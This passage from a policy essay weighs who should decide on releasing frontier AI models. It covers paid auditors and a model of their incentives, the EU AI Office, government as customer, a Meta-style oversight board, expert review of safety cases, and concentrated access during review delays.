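Korbak said that OpenAI cited the way he had communicated with METR as the reason for his dismissal but gave no further details. He said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on ensuring that AI systems can still be monitored, and the researchers' letter said he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. The letter also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors into the company.

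Outsiders cannot settle this without knowing what the three shared. A developer has secrets that an evaluator should not receive casually, and an employee can break a reasonable rule for a good reason. But if employees cannot tell which conversations could get them fired, they will tell an evaluator only what their managers have approved, which leaves the evaluator with the company's own account. A written list of subjects that employees may discuss with an evaluator without asking first would protect both the employees and the secrets.

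OpenAI did not shut METR out altogether. METR's report on attacking OpenAI's monitoring system appeared on October 22, about two weeks after the dismissals became public, though METR may have finished the work earlier.

### Auditors whom the developer hires

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed a voluntary accord that calls for four layers of control (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company would set up internal controls over its models, an internal team would check that they work, an external auditor or evaluator would check them again, and an independent board committee would receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems. Trump told reporters that the accord was morally binding, but it creates no legal requirements.

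*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX have since agreed to hire their auditors by December 31, 2026. The auditors have no deadline to finish. The companies will write their own minimum internal standards for their technical controls and have until January 31 to adopt them, so they may hire auditors a month before there is a standard to audit against.

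The accord gives the auditors no authority over releases. They assess whether a company's controls work, which is narrower than assessing whether a model is safe enough to release. A company could pass with weak controls that work as designed. Either the board committee has to judge whether the controls are strong enough, or someone has to write a stricter standard. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a standards body, which could make audits comparable across companies. But if those companies control it, they have a reason to set requirements that they already meet and that smaller rivals would struggle to afford.

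Illinois has gone further with a law, signed in July 2026, that will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. It is the first state law to do so, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Because the audit is required by law, a developer cannot simply cancel it after a bad year. But an annual audit may come too late for any particular one, since companies now release several models a year.

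A paid auditor has an obvious reason to be lenient, which is that the client may hire someone else. Let *V* be the future profit from keeping the client, *q* the extra chance of losing it after an unfavorable report, and *B* the cost to the auditor, in fines and lost reputation, if it misses a danger and harm follows. If the chance of harm is *p*, the auditor does better to object only when

*pB* > *qV*, that is, when *p* > *qV*/*B*.

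Suppose *V* is 10 and *B* is 20, and that society would want an objection once the chance of harm passes 10 percent.

| Extra chance of losing the client | Chance of harm at which the auditor objects |
|---|---|
| 40% | 20% |
| 20% | 10% |
| 5% | 2.5% |

An auditor that fears losing its client is too lenient. Its bias is one of values, because it may know the risk perfectly well. An auditor with little fear of losing its client is too strict, because it mostly fears blame, and nobody blames it for the benefits lost when it holds up a model. Protecting auditors from their clients therefore does not make them impartial unless something also makes them consider the benefits lost to delay.

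In AI, leniency is probably the greater danger. Harm may appear years after the audit and be hard to trace to anything the auditor missed, which makes *B* small. If *B* were 5 instead of 20, even the middle auditor would wait until the chance of harm passed 40 percent. The formula also applies to an unpaid evaluator such as METR if *V* is the value of continued access.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that this kind of bias can be large. Industrial plants there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors tended to report readings just below the legal limit when the true readings were higher. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) worked with the state regulator to change the system for a random group of plants. The regulator's side assigned auditors to these plants,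 a central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, and other technicians repeated some of their measurements. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants cut their pollution.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much payment alone mattered. The repeated measurements may be hard to copy in AI, because two competent evaluators may disagree about whether a model is deceptive, whereas a technician can put a second probe in a chimney. The other changes would be easier to copy. The six companies could pay into a common fund, and someone other than the company could choose its auditor, though the accord currently leaves each company to hire its own.

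### Governments as regulators and as customers

The European Union has the clearest legal power to stop a model. Under its Artificial Intelligence Act, the European Commission, through its AI Office, can demand documents and test a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to test it. It can also require the provider to reduce a serious risk, and to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that refuses faces a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the timetable the EU adopted in 2024, these powers apply from August 2, 2026.

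Providers can release a model without the Commission's approval, so the AI Office is likely to act when people and businesses already depend on the model, and an official who withdraws it will have to answer to them. In Tetlock and Boettger's drug experiment, that kind of accountability made people reluctant to remove a product already on sale. If the provider has published the model's weights, a recall can't retrieve the copies. The AI Office is better placed to demand safeguards than to withdraw a model, and the Act encourages this by letting the Commission accept a provider's promises and make them binding.

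The AI Office's bias is more likely to come from whom it serves than from developers, who do not pay its staff or decide whether it may examine their models. It has little reason to care about an American company's profits, which could make it too strict, but European firms would complain if it left them with worse models than their competitors had. Its decisions do not yet show which pressure is stronger.

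The US government has relied on voluntary arrangements. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that in August 2026 the government discussed with the leading companies a framework for reviewing frontier models before release, but had no plans to publish it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, found that smaller AI companies were unhappy about the secrecy. A secret standard makes it harder for developers to design a model to fall just below the threshold. But it also prevents outsiders from checking whether officials applied the same standard to everyone, and small companies that haven't seen the standard can't prepare for the review.

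A government may also want to use a model itself. Anthropic asked the Pentagon for assurances that it would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld that designation 2–1 in September 2026, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). A month before the ruling, a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech.

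Meanwhile, the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give more organizations access to Mythos, a model good at finding weaknesses in computer defenses, as Insurance Journal (2026) reported in May. The same administration thus wanted fewer limits on its own use of Anthropic's models and tighter limits on other people's. A trigger that gave this government authority over releases would therefore not reliably put a more cautious party in charge.

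The Pentagon's side has a serious argument that an elected government, not a private company, should decide how a country defends itself. The dispute was also about how a customer could use an AI model, rather than whether the model was safe to release. But an agency that both uses AI models and decides whether they can be released has a reason to overlook risks when acknowledging them would deprive it of a model it wants. The division of duties in Repullo's model suggests keeping release decisions away from the agencies that most want to use the AI models.

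### What Meta's Oversight Board could and could not decide

None of these outsiders is an independent body with the final say over a release. In a September 2026 article in Just Security, Suzanne Nossel, who has served on Meta's Oversight Board, looked to that board for lessons. The board reviews Meta's decisions about posts and accounts on Facebook and Instagram. Meta created the board and funds it through a trust that Meta cannot revoke, so an unwelcome ruling does not put the next year's budget at risk. That makes *q* small in the auditor's formula. Meta has promised to carry out the board's rulings on individual cases unless doing so would break the law.

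The board's best-known case shows how a recipient can hand a decision back. Facebook had suspended Donald Trump indefinitely in January 2021. In May the board upheld the suspension but objected that it had no end date, and gave the company six months to choose a proper penalty. Facebook chose two years. The board had good grounds for insisting that Facebook follow its own rules, but it left the hardest part of the decision to the incumbent. The board also depended on Facebook for facts, and Facebook declined to answer seven of the 46 questions it asked in that case.

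The board's decisions on individual cases bind Meta, but its advice on general policy does not. When Meta ended its American fact-checking program and relaxed its rules on hateful speech in January 2025, the board criticized the haste of the changes but could not block them. A similar board for AI might be able to halt one model but not to stop the developer from rewriting the safety policy that applied to all the others.

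In the comparison's defense, independent funding and binding rulings, even narrow ones, seem to be more than any outside evaluator of AI has today. The comparison is weaker on competence. Lawyers, journalists and former politicians can provide the judgment about speech and harm needed to decide whether a post should stay up, but few of them have the technical skill to judge whether a model's safeguards will hold.

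### A board of experts that reads safety cases

Alternatively, a board of technical experts could judge safety cases. The developer would have to argue, with evidence, that its model cannot do serious harm or that its safeguards would prevent such harm, and the board would look for flaws in the argument. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, which has the information, as in Aghion and Tirole's example of a superior who refuses every proposal until her subordinate proves it harmless.

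In the earlier example, 20 of every 100 models are unsafe, releasing a safe one gains 1 and releasing an unsafe one loses 9. Suppose developers can write a convincing safety case for 76 of the 80 safe models and 6 of the 20 unsafe ones. A board that could not find the flaws would approve all 82, for a total gain of 76 − 54 = 22. An expert board might catch 4 of the 6 unsafe ones and wrongly reject 8 of the 76 safe ones. Its total gain would be 68 − 18 = 50, more than twice as much, even though it would block more safe models.

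METR's review of Anthropic's February report is close to a trial run for an outside review board. METR found problems in the survey and in the argument without training a model of its own. Its work on the August report shows the weakness of relying on such a board. The important difference was between a public version and a private one, so a board that received only the public version would have missed it. The board would need the right to see internal documents and question staff, with penalties for withholding evidence.

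Suitable members are also hard to find. The people most able to criticize a safety case often have worked for the leading developers, hope to do so or have friends there. Gyges' objection to METR would apply to most of them. Excluding everyone with such ties would make the board less competent, so it may be better to bar members from judging recent employers and to publish members' reasons for their decisions. A member who goes easy on a friend would then risk embarrassment in front of other experts.

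### Leaving the decision with the developer

Developers can argue that they should keep release authority because they know the most about their models. They have the training data, the failed experiments and the engineers who noticed something odd. Outsiders arrive late, understand less and may badly overestimate or underestimate the risk. Giving outsiders access to a developer's secrets also creates more targets for attackers. METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models earlier in 2026 and later probed its systems, although it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

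Dessein's model supports this argument for questions of degree, such as how long to delay a release. Garfagnini and colleagues showed that it does not support the argument for a choice between accepting and rejecting. A developer could therefore design the safeguards and propose a schedule, while someone else keeps the right to refuse.

Sharing a developer's knowledge with outsiders is also easier than changing its incentives. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees now have company equipment, desks and internal tools at Anthropic. No similar arrangement makes a developer indifferent to its revenue or its rivals. Anthropic knew more than anyone else about its acceleration in August but still gave the public the less informative wording. The argument for leaving a developer in sole charge is strongest where outsiders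 have no access, but the developer can grant access whenever it likes, so its own secrecy is a poor justification.

### Who has the strongest models during a delay

Requiring a certificate before release may keep a model from the public while the developer's staff, and any government agency with access, can still use it. METR's finding makes this more serious. If models improve twice as fast as before, a three-month review, about as long as METR's own eleven-week assessment, leaves the public as far behind the company as a six-month review used to.

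Concentrated access is dangerous even if the model is safe. A company could use an unreleased model to build its successor, and a state could use one to attack its opponents' computers while the defenders had nothing as good. Mythos was a mild case of this. The White House objected to wider access, which left fewer organizations able to search their own systems for the weaknesses Mythos could find. A body that blocked releases but ignored what happened inside the company might increase the harm it was supposed to prevent.

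Supporters of certification can answer that the delay also keeps the model from criminals, who need to find only one weakness while defenders have to fix them all. Defenders such as hospitals, banks and the maintainers of widely used software might also receive a restricted version first, while the review continues. But the government or developer that chooses who counts as a defender may favor its friends.

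Reviews would work better if they began before the model was finished and also covered internal use. A certificate required only at release would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face. Under the accord, companies are already asked to monitor their models during training. If evaluators worked alongside the developer from the start, as METR's staff now do at Anthropic, they would have less to check at the end. Someone would also need the power to restrict the model inside the company, and neither METR nor the accord's auditors have that power.
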